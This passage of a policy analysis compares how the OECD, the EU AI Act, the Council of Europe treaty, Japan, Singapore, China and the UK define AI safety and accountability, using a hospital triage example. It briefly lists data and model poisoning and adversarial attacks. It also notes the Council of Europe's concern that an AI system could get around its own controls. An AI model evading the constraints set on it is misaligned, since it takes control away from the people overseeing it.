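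The EU AI Act is the most detailed on attacks. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The legislature then lists kinds of attack that a provider may need to prevent, detect and respond to:

- Data poisoning: someone tampers with the training data, for example by slipping false triage records into the set that the software firm uses.
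- Model poisoning: someone tampers with a component before the firm gets it, such as the laboratory's model.
- Adversarial examples: someone writes an input designed to cause a mistake, for example a patient who has learned which phrases move people up the list.
- Confidentiality attacks: someone extracts information that the system should keep private, such as patients' records.

The article treats accidents separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become part of the input for later outputs. If the triage product learned from its own rankings, wrongly placing some women near the bottom would make it more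 likely to place similar women there.

An engineer might read "as resilient as possible" as a demand for every feasible protection whatever the cost, while a sales manager might read it as a promise to do what the budget allows. The article also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. This duty is useful because it is easy to check, but it might not have protected the woman if the firm had declared only an average.

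Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. According to *Article 15* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the Act, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027.

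### A treaty clause with little in it

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI binds the states that join, which should in theory make it stronger than any recommendation, but its clause on safety is among the weakest. Article 12 requires each state to take, "as appropriate", measures to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, which "could include" requirements for adequate quality and security (Council of Europe, 2024). Under this wording, a government could plausibly claim to have complied by funding a conference on technical standards.

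The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) mentions robustness, safety, security, accuracy, performance and data quality, and describes technical standards and assurance schemes as ways to verify them. It also says systems should be "secure and safe by design", so that developers treat safety as a core requirement from the beginning. An explanatory report helps people interpret a treaty, but it can't make optional measures mandatory.

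Article 16 of the treaty is firmer, requiring states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, those measures must require testing before a system's first use and again after a significant modification. The state must apply the treaty to a public hospital. For a private one, it must "address" the risks, but may choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking other suitable measures.

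The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. In June 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch Treaty Database, an official register, still showed no date of entry into force next to the EU's ratification.

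The table sets the safety clauses side by side and adds the person or organisation that each one obliges to act.

| Clause | Conditions covered | Standard | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, principle 1.4 | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, adverse conditions | No unreasonable risk | Nobody named |
| EU expert group, technical robustness | Ordinary operation, failure and attack | Reliable behaviour and minimal unintended harm | Nobody named |
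| NIST, "safe" | Conditions defined in advance | No danger to life, health, property or the environment | Organisations that choose to follow NIST |
| UNESCO, safety and security | The whole life cycle | Elimination of unwanted harm | Nobody named |
| Council of Europe, Article 12 | The whole life cycle | Whatever the state finds appropriate | States |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and attacks | An appropriate level | Providers, under Article 16 of the Act |

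Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who must meet its requirements either, but Article 16 makes providers responsible for ensuring that their high-risk systems comply.

### "Unreasonable", "as appropriate" and "state of the art"

The OECD doesn't explain what makes a risk unreasonable. Courts have a long history of answering this question in cases about negligence. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula in 1947: a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

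B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check a patient's ranking, and checking 1,000 patients would catch five urgent ones whom the product had ranked too low. The checks would take about 33 hours, or less than seven hours for each urgent patient caught, and almost anyone would call it unreasonable to skip them. If each check took twenty minutes and the nurses caught only one such patient, they would spend 333 hours during which they couldn't treat anybody else, and reasonable people would disagree about whether to do the checks.

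In a negligence case, a judge or jury settles that disagreement after the harm, and later companies can learn from the result. No court rules on the OECD's recommendation, so the software firm and the hospital each decide for themselves before any harm occurs. Nobody publishes these decisions, so later companies can't learn from them.

"As appropriate" leaves even more open, because a duty qualified this way may not apply in a given case. The OECD wants mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. A firm that thought an override inappropriate for its product could leave it out and still claim to follow the principle. The treaty uses the same phrase, which leaves the decision to governments. Each state has to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, so other governments can comment, but the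 conference can't fine anyone.

Under the AI Act, the provider first decides what counts as an "appropriate level" of robustness. National market surveillance authorities can find that level too low, and a court can review their decision. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the Act's terms for robustness and cybersecurity, to inform the people who will define them through harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and benchmarks.

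*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the legislature as having made some "ethical principles" binding for high-risk systems. Applying a binding principle eventually requires a number or a test, but Article 15 only tells the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Most of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies have many representatives on the committees that write these standards, so the industry will have a large say in what the requirements mean in practice.

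"State of the art" means the best that current knowledge and practice allow. The standard can protect the public, because a firm that ignores a well-known safeguard falls short of it. It can also protect the firm, which can't be at fault for failing to do what nobody knows how to do. The OECD attaches the phrase to its clauses on oversight, transparency and accountability. The Council of Europe uses it for explanations of AI outputs, and its drafters admit that even a system's designers often can't trace exactly how it produced a particular output. If nobody can reliably explain a language model's rankings, a triage product that lacks such explanations still matches the state of the art, but that doesn't settle whether a hospital should use it.

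There are good reasons for this vagueness. The OECD wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and a specific error rate agreed in 2019 would have looked outdated within a few years. Governments with very different legal systems also had to sign up to it. Statutes often use vague terms too, but regulators and courts make them more precise, whereas a recommendation relies on its readers to do so.

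### Four meanings of accountability

Four duties commonly go under the name of accountability, and an organisation can carry out any one of them without the others. In the hospital case they would look like this:

- Answering for outcomes: a named person or company has to explain why the woman waited four hours, and faces consequences if the explanation is poor.
- Keeping records, or traceability: the firm can produce the ranking, the version of the model and the data behind it.
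- Managing risk: before the sale and afterwards, the firm looks for ways in which the product could hurt patients and reduces them.
- Giving redress: the woman can complain to somebody who has the power to put things right.

The hospital might have perfect logs of a ranking even though no one is accountable for it. The firm might have managed its risks diligently and judged this one acceptable, but that would not help the woman.

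Under OECD principle 1.5, AI actors should be accountable for the "proper functioning" of AI systems and for respecting the other principles. They should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that someone can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries, and they should manage risk at each phase of the life cycle. The OECD does not call for redress beyond the information covered by its transparency principle.

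The expert group did include redress. The European Commission's summary also places responsibility for AI systems "and their outcomes" under accountability, but it places traceability under transparency. UNESCO asks for all four and is unusually firm about responsibility for outcomes. It says it must always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, so the AI itself cannot be blamed.

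The Council of Europe's treaty also covers all four, and is stronger on accountability than on reliability. Its explanatory report describes accountability as the ability to trace decisions "back to specific individuals or entities", and suggests civil or criminal liability as possible means. Article 14 requires states to ensure that affected people get enough information to contest a decision and have an effective way to complain to an authority.

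That article's information duties cover only systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and people can contest only decisions made using the system or "substantially informed" by it. Each state defines both phrases for itself. When the nurses used the ranked list without checking it, the list clearly determined who waited. A nurse who glances at the list on a quiet day and agrees with it has also used it, but governments could disagree about whether the system substantially informed her decision.

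| Text | Answering for outcomes | Records | Managing risk | Redress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | AI actors, according to role | Datasets, processes and decisions | At each phase of the life cycle | Information only |
| EU expert group | Yes, but nobody named | Yes, mostly under transparency | Identify, reduce and report harm | Yes |
| NIST | Senior managers, for decisions about risk | Documentation throughout | The purpose of the whole framework | A process for appeals |
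| UNESCO | Always a person or legal entity | Systems open to tracing and audit | Impact assessment | Governments investigate and redress harm |
| Council of Europe | States must ensure it | Documentation of relevant systems | States must ensure it | Complaint to an authority |
| EU AI Act | Fines for companies | Technical files and automatic logs | Article 9 | Complaint to an authority; some rights to an explanation |

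Even when a document provides for redress, it may not provide for compensation. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, which can order a company to fix or withdraw a product. Compensation has to come from other laws, such as the EU's product liability rules, which a 2024 directive extended to software.

### The US military's version

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) applies the same vocabulary to a very different organisation, the US Department of Defense. The board, an independent advisory committee, proposed that the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in combat and elsewhere. It spent 15 months on the work, consulted more than 100 experts and tried out the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise.

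The board's "traceable" principle is mainly about the department's own engineers. Technical experts should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, including "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation. The OECD wants records so that actors can respond to inquiries, which suggests that the inquiries might come from outside. A department could meet the board's principle without showing its records to anyone outside.

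"Governable" is closer to safety than to accountability. A system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it shows unintended behaviour, especially behaviour that escalates a conflict. The board accepted automated deactivation, in which another machine might switch the system off, because some military systems act faster than a person can react.

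The board's clause on reliability is stricter than any comparable OECD provision. A system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and the department should test its safety, security and robustness within that domain across its whole life cycle. If a military hospital wanted the triage product, the software firm would have to state where the product is meant to work. The product was trained on records from a few city hospitals. If the firm had disclosed this in an honest description of the domain, a rural hospital would have known that the product was not meant for it.

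None of the five principles provides redress. The board relied on the law of war and on the department's existing procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, in which people answer to their superiors. The principles don't entitle a foreign civilian whom a system harmed by mistake to an explanation. The Council of Europe's treaty wouldn't help her either, because it excludes national defence.

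The department adopted a version of the board's principles in February 2020, according to *A Closer Look*, from its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The board had written that human beings should remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted text, reproduced in the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, keeps personnel responsible for "development, deployment and use" but omits outcomes. The omission may have been only an edit for length, since commanders still answer for outcomes under the law of war, but it removed the one word in the principles that dealt directly with responsibility for results.

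### How a change of heading altered a count

In May 2024, the OECD expanded its clauses on traceability and risk management and moved them from the principle on robustness, security and safety to the one on accountability, which it calls "the most appropriate principle for these concepts". The revision also added risks related to labour and intellectual property rights to those that AI actors should manage, and asked AI actors to co-operate with suppliers, users and others in managing risks.

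In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) describe how the OECD's changes affected their comparison of national AI rules. For Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation around the world, they had matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the OECD's five principles. When the OECD changed its text, they moved requirements on assessing, disclosing, managing, monitoring and notifying risk from safety to accountability.

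The share of requirements under accountability rose by 8 points to 32 percent, and the share under robustness, security and safety fell by 7 points. The shift was largest where rules rely heavily on risk management. In Canada and the United States the accountability share rose by 16 points, and in Canada the safety share fell by 19 points.

No government had changed its rules. Suppose a country's AI law contains 20 requirements, and the researchers match eight to safety, five to accountability and seven to other principles. Four of the eight safety requirements concern risk. If the researchers move those four to accountability, safety falls from 40 to 20 percent of the law and accountability rises from 25 to 45 percent, but every company's obligations stay the same. Giardini and Fritz explain this, but a reader who compared an old chart with a new one might easily conclude that governments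 had lost interest in safety and turned to accountability.

In the 2019 version of the recommendation, the safety principle named AI actors only in its clauses on traceability and risk management. With those clauses moved, the current principle doesn't name anyone who has to act. To find out who is supposed to make AI safe, a reader has to go to principle 1.5, which makes AI actors accountable for respecting all the other principles.

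The OECD also rearranged its clauses on information. Under the 2019 text, people who wanted to challenge an output were to get plain information about the factors and logic behind it. In the current text, the plain information is meant to help people understand an output, and AI actors need to provide it only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should get information that enables them to do so. Giardini and Fritz describe the opposite change, from understanding to challenging, but the current wording doesn't support that. The new clause could be better for the woman in the emergency department, because the information should enable her to challenge the output, or worse, because the clause no longer specifies what that information is.

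### From stopping a system to controlling AI

The revision also added the clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems. In its summary of the changes, the OECD describes this as happening "by human interaction", but the clause doesn't mention humans, so an automatic cut-off would satisfy it.

The OECD was fairly late to this idea. The expert group had already described three degrees of human oversight in 2019, which the European Commission lists as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. With a human in the loop, a nurse approves every ranking. With a human on the loop, she watches the system work and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system. On busy nights the rural hospital had only human-in-command oversight, because its managers had decided to use the list but nobody was watching it.

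The Defense Innovation Board's "governable" principle dates from 2019. NIST's 2023 framework mentions the ability to shut down or modify systems that depart from their expected behaviour. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

All of these provide the ability to intervene. Any of the nurses at the rural hospital could have ignored the list, but they didn't have the time. The Council of Europe came a little closer to the problem when it wrote that people who oversee AI need "the necessary competence, training and authority". It also wanted some systems to have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This addresses the possibility that a system gets around its own controls, which is a different concern from a faulty product.

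By late 2026 heads of government were talking about control in much broader terms. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His concern was AI that develops further AI with little or no human involvement. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

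- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before then. Stepping in when AI goes wrong is roughly what the OECD's override clause covers. Independent checking goes beyond the OECD's accountability principle, which doesn't require outsiders to examine the records.

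The larger change is in what humans are supposed to control. A stop button in an emergency department has no effect on a laboratory where AI systems are designing their successors. The Council of Europe's treaty mostly doesn't cover that laboratory either, because it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act has a similar exemption for work before release. An agreement on Burnham's principle would need to specify what triggers the duty during development and who holds it, because "humans" could mean the laboratory's engineers, its directors or a government.

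The United States and China have been vaguer still. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more generally in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Requiring involvement is also much weaker than requiring control, because an officer who approves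 every target a system proposes, with no time to check any of them, is involved in each decision.

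## The view that every actor should carry duties according to its role

Most intergovernmental texts on AI call on everyone involved in a system's life cycle to do what fits their role, rather than choosing between regulating the technology and regulating its use. The OECD asks all AI actors to implement its principles "according to their respective roles". It bases their accountability on their roles and the context, and for managing risks it also takes into account "their ability to act".

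An actor's role is what it does in the life cycle, such as training a model or operating a product. The context is the setting, so an emergency department has to take more care than a library. The ability to act is what an organisation can change. The OECD mentions this ability only in its clause on managing risk, not in its clause on accountability for a system's "proper functioning". A rural hospital that can't retrain a model therefore has few duties over the model under the risk clause, but it might still have to answer for how the system worked. The OECD doesn't say whether it intended this difference.

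The laboratory's role is also open to argument. Building a model is a phase of the life cycle, so the laboratory is an AI actor. But the OECD refers to "suppliers of AI knowledge", and its definition of AI knowledge includes models. The laboratory could argue that it is only a supplier, and the OECD mentions suppliers only as parties for AI actors to co-operate with "as appropriate". This argument is weak because a supplier can also be an AI actor.

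### Why spread the duties

In the hospital case, the laboratory can find out how its model handles rare descriptions of symptoms, but it has never heard of the hospital. The software firm knows that its triage records came from cities. Only the hospital's managers know that nurses skip the check on busy nights. Each has information that the other two need, and each controls something that the others can't change. If the law put every duty on one of them, the laboratory would have to supervise night shifts, or the hospital would have to correct a model that it has no access to.

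Some invented numbers show what several layers of protection can do. Suppose the model misreads 20 of every 100 unusual cases. The product flags half of those 20 as uncertain and sends them to a nurse, who ranks them correctly. Nurses also look over the rest of the list and catch half of the remaining errors, which leaves

20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5

patients in the wrong place. If the firm and the hospital dropped their checks because the law made only the laboratory responsible, all 20 would be in the wrong place. The laboratory would have to cut its model's errors by three quarters just to get back to five.

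The calculation holds only if each layer works equally well whatever the others do. That is optimistic, because giving everybody a duty can encourage each of them to rely on the others. Suppose the firm improves its product so that it misses only 4 of the 20 errors instead of 10. If nurses still caught half of those, only 2 patients would be in the wrong place. But if the nurses noticed how good the flags had become and stopped checking anything without one, the number would be 4, only one fewer than before.

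Legal scholarship offers a rival approach. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The OECD's phrase about ability to act suggests a similar test, but the OECD never singles out one party, as Calabresi wanted to. His approach gives that party a strong reason to act, provided that somebody can identify it, which isn't easy in the hospital case. The hospital could have avoided the harm cheaply by making a nurse check the list, but the firm could have avoided it in every hospital at once by testing its product on rural patients.

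### Japan's division into three roles

The OECD leaves readers to work out what each role involves. The most detailed attempt to do so is the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The guidelines have no legal force, and the current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. They divide businesses into three groups:

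- AI developers train models and build AI systems.
- AI providers put those systems into products and services and supply them to customers. (An EU "provider" is closer to a Japanese developer and provider combined.)
- AI business users use the results in their own work, as the hospital does.

One company can have several roles. The software firm is a provider because it sells the triage product. It is also a developer, because the ministries count further training that adds knowledge of a specific field as development. It must therefore train on representative data, a duty that suits a firm whose records come from a few city hospitals. The hospitals have no duties for supplying those records, because the guidelines leave out data suppliers and make whoever uses the data responsible for it.

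Developers, providers and business users all follow ten common principles, and a table lists further tasks for each role. For safety, developers describe the uses in which their AI is safe. Providers keep within that description and examine how their customers' settings differ from what developers expected. Business users keep within the limits the provider sets and consider the risks before relying on an output. If they use an output to evaluate a particular person, they should tell that person and have a human make a reasonable judgement, allowing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

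This works well if each description is accurate when it reaches the next company. The laboratory had hardly tested its model on medicine, so its description might not mention triage. The firm could then compare the rural hospital only with what it knew about where its own records came from.

When responsibilities overlap, the Japanese ministries want the businesses to settle who is responsible for what "through contracts or social promises (voluntary commitments)". They also want each business to appoint a person responsible for its accountability. Contracts can be far more precise than any guideline, and the companies know their own product. But a rural hospital buying an AI system will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and its patients take no part in the negotiation. The vendor's lawyers have every reason to leave as much responsibility as possible to the hospital.

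The ministries also reproduce principles from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, an example of how wording written for one role weakens when governments extend it to every role. In October 2023 the G7 published eleven principles for organisations developing advanced AI. That December it asked all AI actors to apply them "when and as relevant and appropriate", while conceding that some elements suit only developers. One of the eleven is to prioritise research on reducing risks, and a rural hospital with no researchers has to decide for itself whether that is relevant.

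### Singapore's answer to gaps in the chain

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, has used two approaches to allocating responsibility. One, in the generative AI framework it published with the AI Verify Foundation in 2024, borrowed from cloud computing. Cloud companies publish lists of which security tasks are theirs, such as protecting the data centre, and which are the customer's, such as protecting its own passwords. The framework suggested dividing responsibility for generative AI similarly, by how much control each party has, with indemnities and insurance for harms that this division misses.

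IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers agents that plan and take actions, such as making payments or changing records. Its default position is that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable for the agents' behaviours and actions". It then describes the rest of the chain, including model developers, companies that sell agent platforms, suppliers of the tools that agents use, and end users. It warns that involving so many parties can end up "diffusing accountability".

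IMDA also divides responsibility inside the deploying organisation. Leaders decide what agents may do, product teams test and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report problems. The deployer should use contracts with outside parties to settle matters such as security and performance guarantees. If a gap remains, the deployer should reconsider whether the deployment is worth the risk, and perhaps use a different product or restrict the use. A hospital that couldn't get the firm to guarantee the product's accuracy for rural patients would have good reason to keep the old triage system on busy nights.

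The triage product is barely an agent, since it only produces a list, but the authority's advice on oversight fits it closely. The authority gives final decisions in healthcare as an example of decisions that may need human approval, and it wants organisations to audit whether approvals are effective. An audit of the rural hospital would have found that nobody gave approval on some nights.

Holding the deployer responsible by default clearly helps the woman who waited four hours, because she knows which hospital she went to and may never have heard of the other two companies. But the hospital then has to answer for faults it can't see or repair. It can refuse a bad contract, but if every supplier offers the same terms, refusing means doing without the technology.

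### When a role changes: Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Roles on paper can become wrong once somebody alters a product. The EU legislature dealt with this in Article 25 of the AI Act, under which another organisation takes on the provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. A hospital chain that sold the triage product to other hospitals under its own brand would do this.
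- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is one that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If the hospital retrained the product on its own records, it could easily reach this point.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that bought a general office chatbot and used it to rank emergency patients would be in this position.

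The last case is important for general-purpose AI because anybody can give a chatbot a high-risk job without altering it. Article 25 makes whoever does so responsible for testing and documentation, but a hospital, for example, knows little about how a chatbot works inside. The original provider must therefore co-operate by handing over information and giving reasonable technical access and help, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could do that with one sentence in its terms of service, which would leave the hospital with all the duties and much less help.

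Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The software firm could therefore insist on an agreement with the laboratory. Like the other high-risk rules, these apply to the triage product only from December 2027.

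The hospital's conduct on busy nights probably wouldn't make it a provider, because it didn't rebrand the product, alter the software or use it for anything other than triage. It would remain a deployer, with the lighter duties of following the instructions for use and assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the firm's instructions required a check on every patient, the hospital breached them. If they only recommended "appropriate human review", the firm and the hospital could argue about whether a tired nurse glancing at a screen counted as appropriate review.

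Deciding who modified what can also be difficult, partly because, as Sun and colleagues describe, the boundary between models and systems is unclear. In Ferrario's example of the triage system retrained every night, the supplier and the hospital could each plausibly claim that the other made the modification that mattered.

### China's division by source of risk

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* starts from risks and gets to actors later. A national cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 published it in September 2025, a year after version 1.0, and it is not legally binding. It sorts risks into three groups and gives countermeasures for each:

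- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including models, data and the systems they run on. The triage model's weakness with rare descriptions is one.
- Application risks arise when people use or misuse the technology. The unchecked list is an example.
- Derivative risks follow from applying AI widely, and include effects on employment and people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

Version 1.0 had only the first two groups. The addition is useful because harm can build up even when every organisation does its job properly. Suppose that after ten years of good triage software, few nurses in the country can sort patients without it, and a network failure takes the software down. No single laboratory, firm or hospital caused the loss of skill, and none could have prevented it alone. A list of duties by role obviously covers a badly tested product, but it doesn't obviously cover this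 kind of harm unless it also gives a role to governments or professional bodies.

The source of a risk doesn't always determine who should act on it. The firm's city records created an inherent risk, but the firm also sells the application. TC260 partly addresses this in a separate set of guidelines for different activities, from developing models to building, running and using applications.

Chinese regulators have gone further in binding rules on a narrower subject. Since 1 September 2025 they have required labels on AI-generated content and divided the work among four parties. Services that generate content add the labels, platforms that distribute it look for them, app stores check that apps comply, and users who post such content declare it. Labeling is simple enough for each party to know whether it has done its part, which would be much harder if the task were deciding whether a triage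 product is safe for a particular hospital.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a new, more general article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not divide duties between developers and deployers, so companies still have to look for those in more specific rules.

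### The Council of Europe's treaty and private companies

The Council of Europe's treaty leaves much of the division of duties to the states that join it and to the EU. Article 3 treats private actors working on behalf of public authorities like the authorities themselves. For all other private actors, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take other appropriate measures.

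The declarations so far differ. Norway declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU declared that it will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them. A private hospital in the EU therefore finds its duties mainly in the AI Act, and the treaty adds little that would change its conduct.

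Even the line between public and private actors can be unclear. A contractor that runs an emergency department for a public authority acts on the authority's behalf. A firm that only sells the department software probably doesn't, although its software may influence which patients wait more than anything the contractor does.

By the end of June 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, but no state had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so at least four states still have to ratify. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. For example, if four states had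 ratified on 20 December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

### The hospital case, duty by duty

The table applies the role-based reading to the three organisations, using mainly the Japanese guidelines because they are the most specific.

| Duty | Who has it | How they could point to each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the model's weakness with rare descriptions | Laboratory and firm | The laboratory never offered the model for triage; the firm relied on the laboratory's documentation |
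| Train on representative records | Firm | Little room, since the firm chose the records |
| Check that the product suits a rural hospital | Firm and hospital | The firm says the hospital knew its own patients; the hospital says the firm knew its own data |
| Have a nurse check the list | Hospital | The hospital says the firm sold the product as a way to save nurses' time |
| Notice errors after installation | Firm and hospital | The firm sees rankings but not diagnoses; the hospital sees diagnoses but not a pattern across hospitals |
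| Explain the ranking to the woman | Hospital, with the firm's help | The hospital needs the firm's records, and the firm may need the laboratory's |

The role-based reading works well for the second and fourth rows, where one organisation clearly had control. The hospital may be right to complain about the firm's advertising, but its own managers decided to let nurses skip the check.

This view does worst on whether the product suited a rural hospital. The Japanese ministries ask a provider to examine how its customers' settings differ from "those that AI developers expect". They ask a business user to confirm that a system works according to its "intended specifications". Suppose the firm specified 95 percent agreement with experienced clinicians, averaged over all patients. The hospital could test the product, find 95 percent agreement and conclude that it had done its duty, even though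 the product regularly misplaced women with unusual symptoms. The firm could say that the laboratory had expected no particular setting, so there was no difference to examine. That excuse fits the literal wording, but a fair-minded reader would reject it because the firm did some of the development itself and knew which hospitals its records came from.

Noticing errors after installation is different, because neither organisation could do it alone. A nurse who learns that one patient near the bottom of the list had a heart attack will probably think it was bad luck. The firm could see a pattern if 40 hospitals each sent it one such case, but they would have to send the diagnoses as well as the rankings. The OECD's call for co-operation between actors is the right idea here, but to be useful it has to become an agreement about who sends what to whom, and how soon.

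A default would help when the firm and the hospital both disown a duty. Under the Japanese guidelines, who holds the duty depends on the contract. IMDA would expect the hospital to take it on, while the EU legislature gave the firm most of the duties for the product itself. I expect the EU's choice to work best for the rural mismatch, since the firm can fix its product once for every customer, and IMDA's for the night shift, since only the hospital can put a nurse in front of the screen.

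The woman's quickest way around the dispute over who is to blame may be a rule that lets her claim from any company at fault and leaves the companies to split the cost. The EU's 2024 product liability directive works roughly like this for products sold after 9 December 2026. If the triage product was defective, she could claim full compensation from the firm, or from the laboratory if a defect in its model caused the problem. For the hospital's part, she would have to rely on ordinary negligence or medical law, because a hospital that only used the product isn't its manufacturer.

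## The view that obligations should attach to uses

Some governments, and many people in the AI industry, would base obligations on what people use AI for instead of dividing them along the supply chain. On this view, an obligation should apply when AI does a job that could hurt someone, such as ranking emergency patients, and should require that the job be done safely. No obligations would attach to a model that nobody has put to use yet.

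### The case for regulating uses

How dangerous a tool is depends on how it is used. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The harm caused by a given error rate also depends on the use. Suppose a chatbot misreads one message in 100. A clothing shop with 10,000 enquiries would send 100 customers to the wrong page about returns, while an emergency department with 10,000 patients would put 100 of them in the wrong place in the queue. The model is equally accurate in both, but a rule strict enough for the hospital would be far too strict for the shop.

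Existing regulators also know their sectors. A medicines regulator employs people who can judge a clinical trial, and a financial regulator employs people who know how banks decide on loans. A new AI agency would have to learn both subjects, and companies would answer to two regulators for one product.

Finally, rules about outcomes last longer than rules about techniques. The UK's Equality Act dates from 2010, well before modern language models, but an employer that rejects candidates because of their sex breaks the Act whether a manager or a model drew up the shortlist. Rules written in 2010 for the machine learning methods of the day would probably have been useless by 2023.

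### The UK white paper and its exception

The UK government white paper of March 2023 states this view most clearly, in a section headed "Regulating the use – not the technology". Ministers refused to assign "rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies" and said they would regulate according to the outcomes AI is likely to produce in particular applications. It would be wrong to call every use of AI in critical infrastructure high-risk, for instance, because software that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be fairly low-risk. Similarly, a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing retailer shouldn't face the same rules as one that helps with medical diagnosis.

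Ministers also wanted regulators to consider the harm of not using AI. If the triage product shortens the wait for most patients, a regulator that blocks it is responsible for the longer waits.

Ministers left it to existing regulators to make the five principles specific. Under the safety principle, a regulator might require companies to test their systems regularly. Under the fairness principle, it might publish a description of what fairness means in its sector. Ministers also avoided a rigid legal definition of AI. They described it by two characteristics, adaptivity (it learns patterns that people may not be able to see) and autonomy (it can make some decisions without a human's ongoing control). They argued that this was enough because they weren't writing blanket rules for particular technologies. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of deciding where a model ends and a system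 begins, since a regulator checking whether patients are safe doesn't have to decide whether a filter counts as a model.

The white paper's weak point is the allocation of responsibility. In one of its case studies, liability is unclear when an automated healthcare triage system gives incorrect medical advice, which could make it harder for the patient to get redress. Ministers thought legal responsibility should go to whoever is best able to identify, assess and mitigate the risks, but decided it was too soon to change the law. They worried that too much liability for businesses that only use AI would discourage adoption, and that too much for developers of foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) would hamper innovation. They also found that many regulators lacked technical expertise in AI, and conceded that language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's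 remit.

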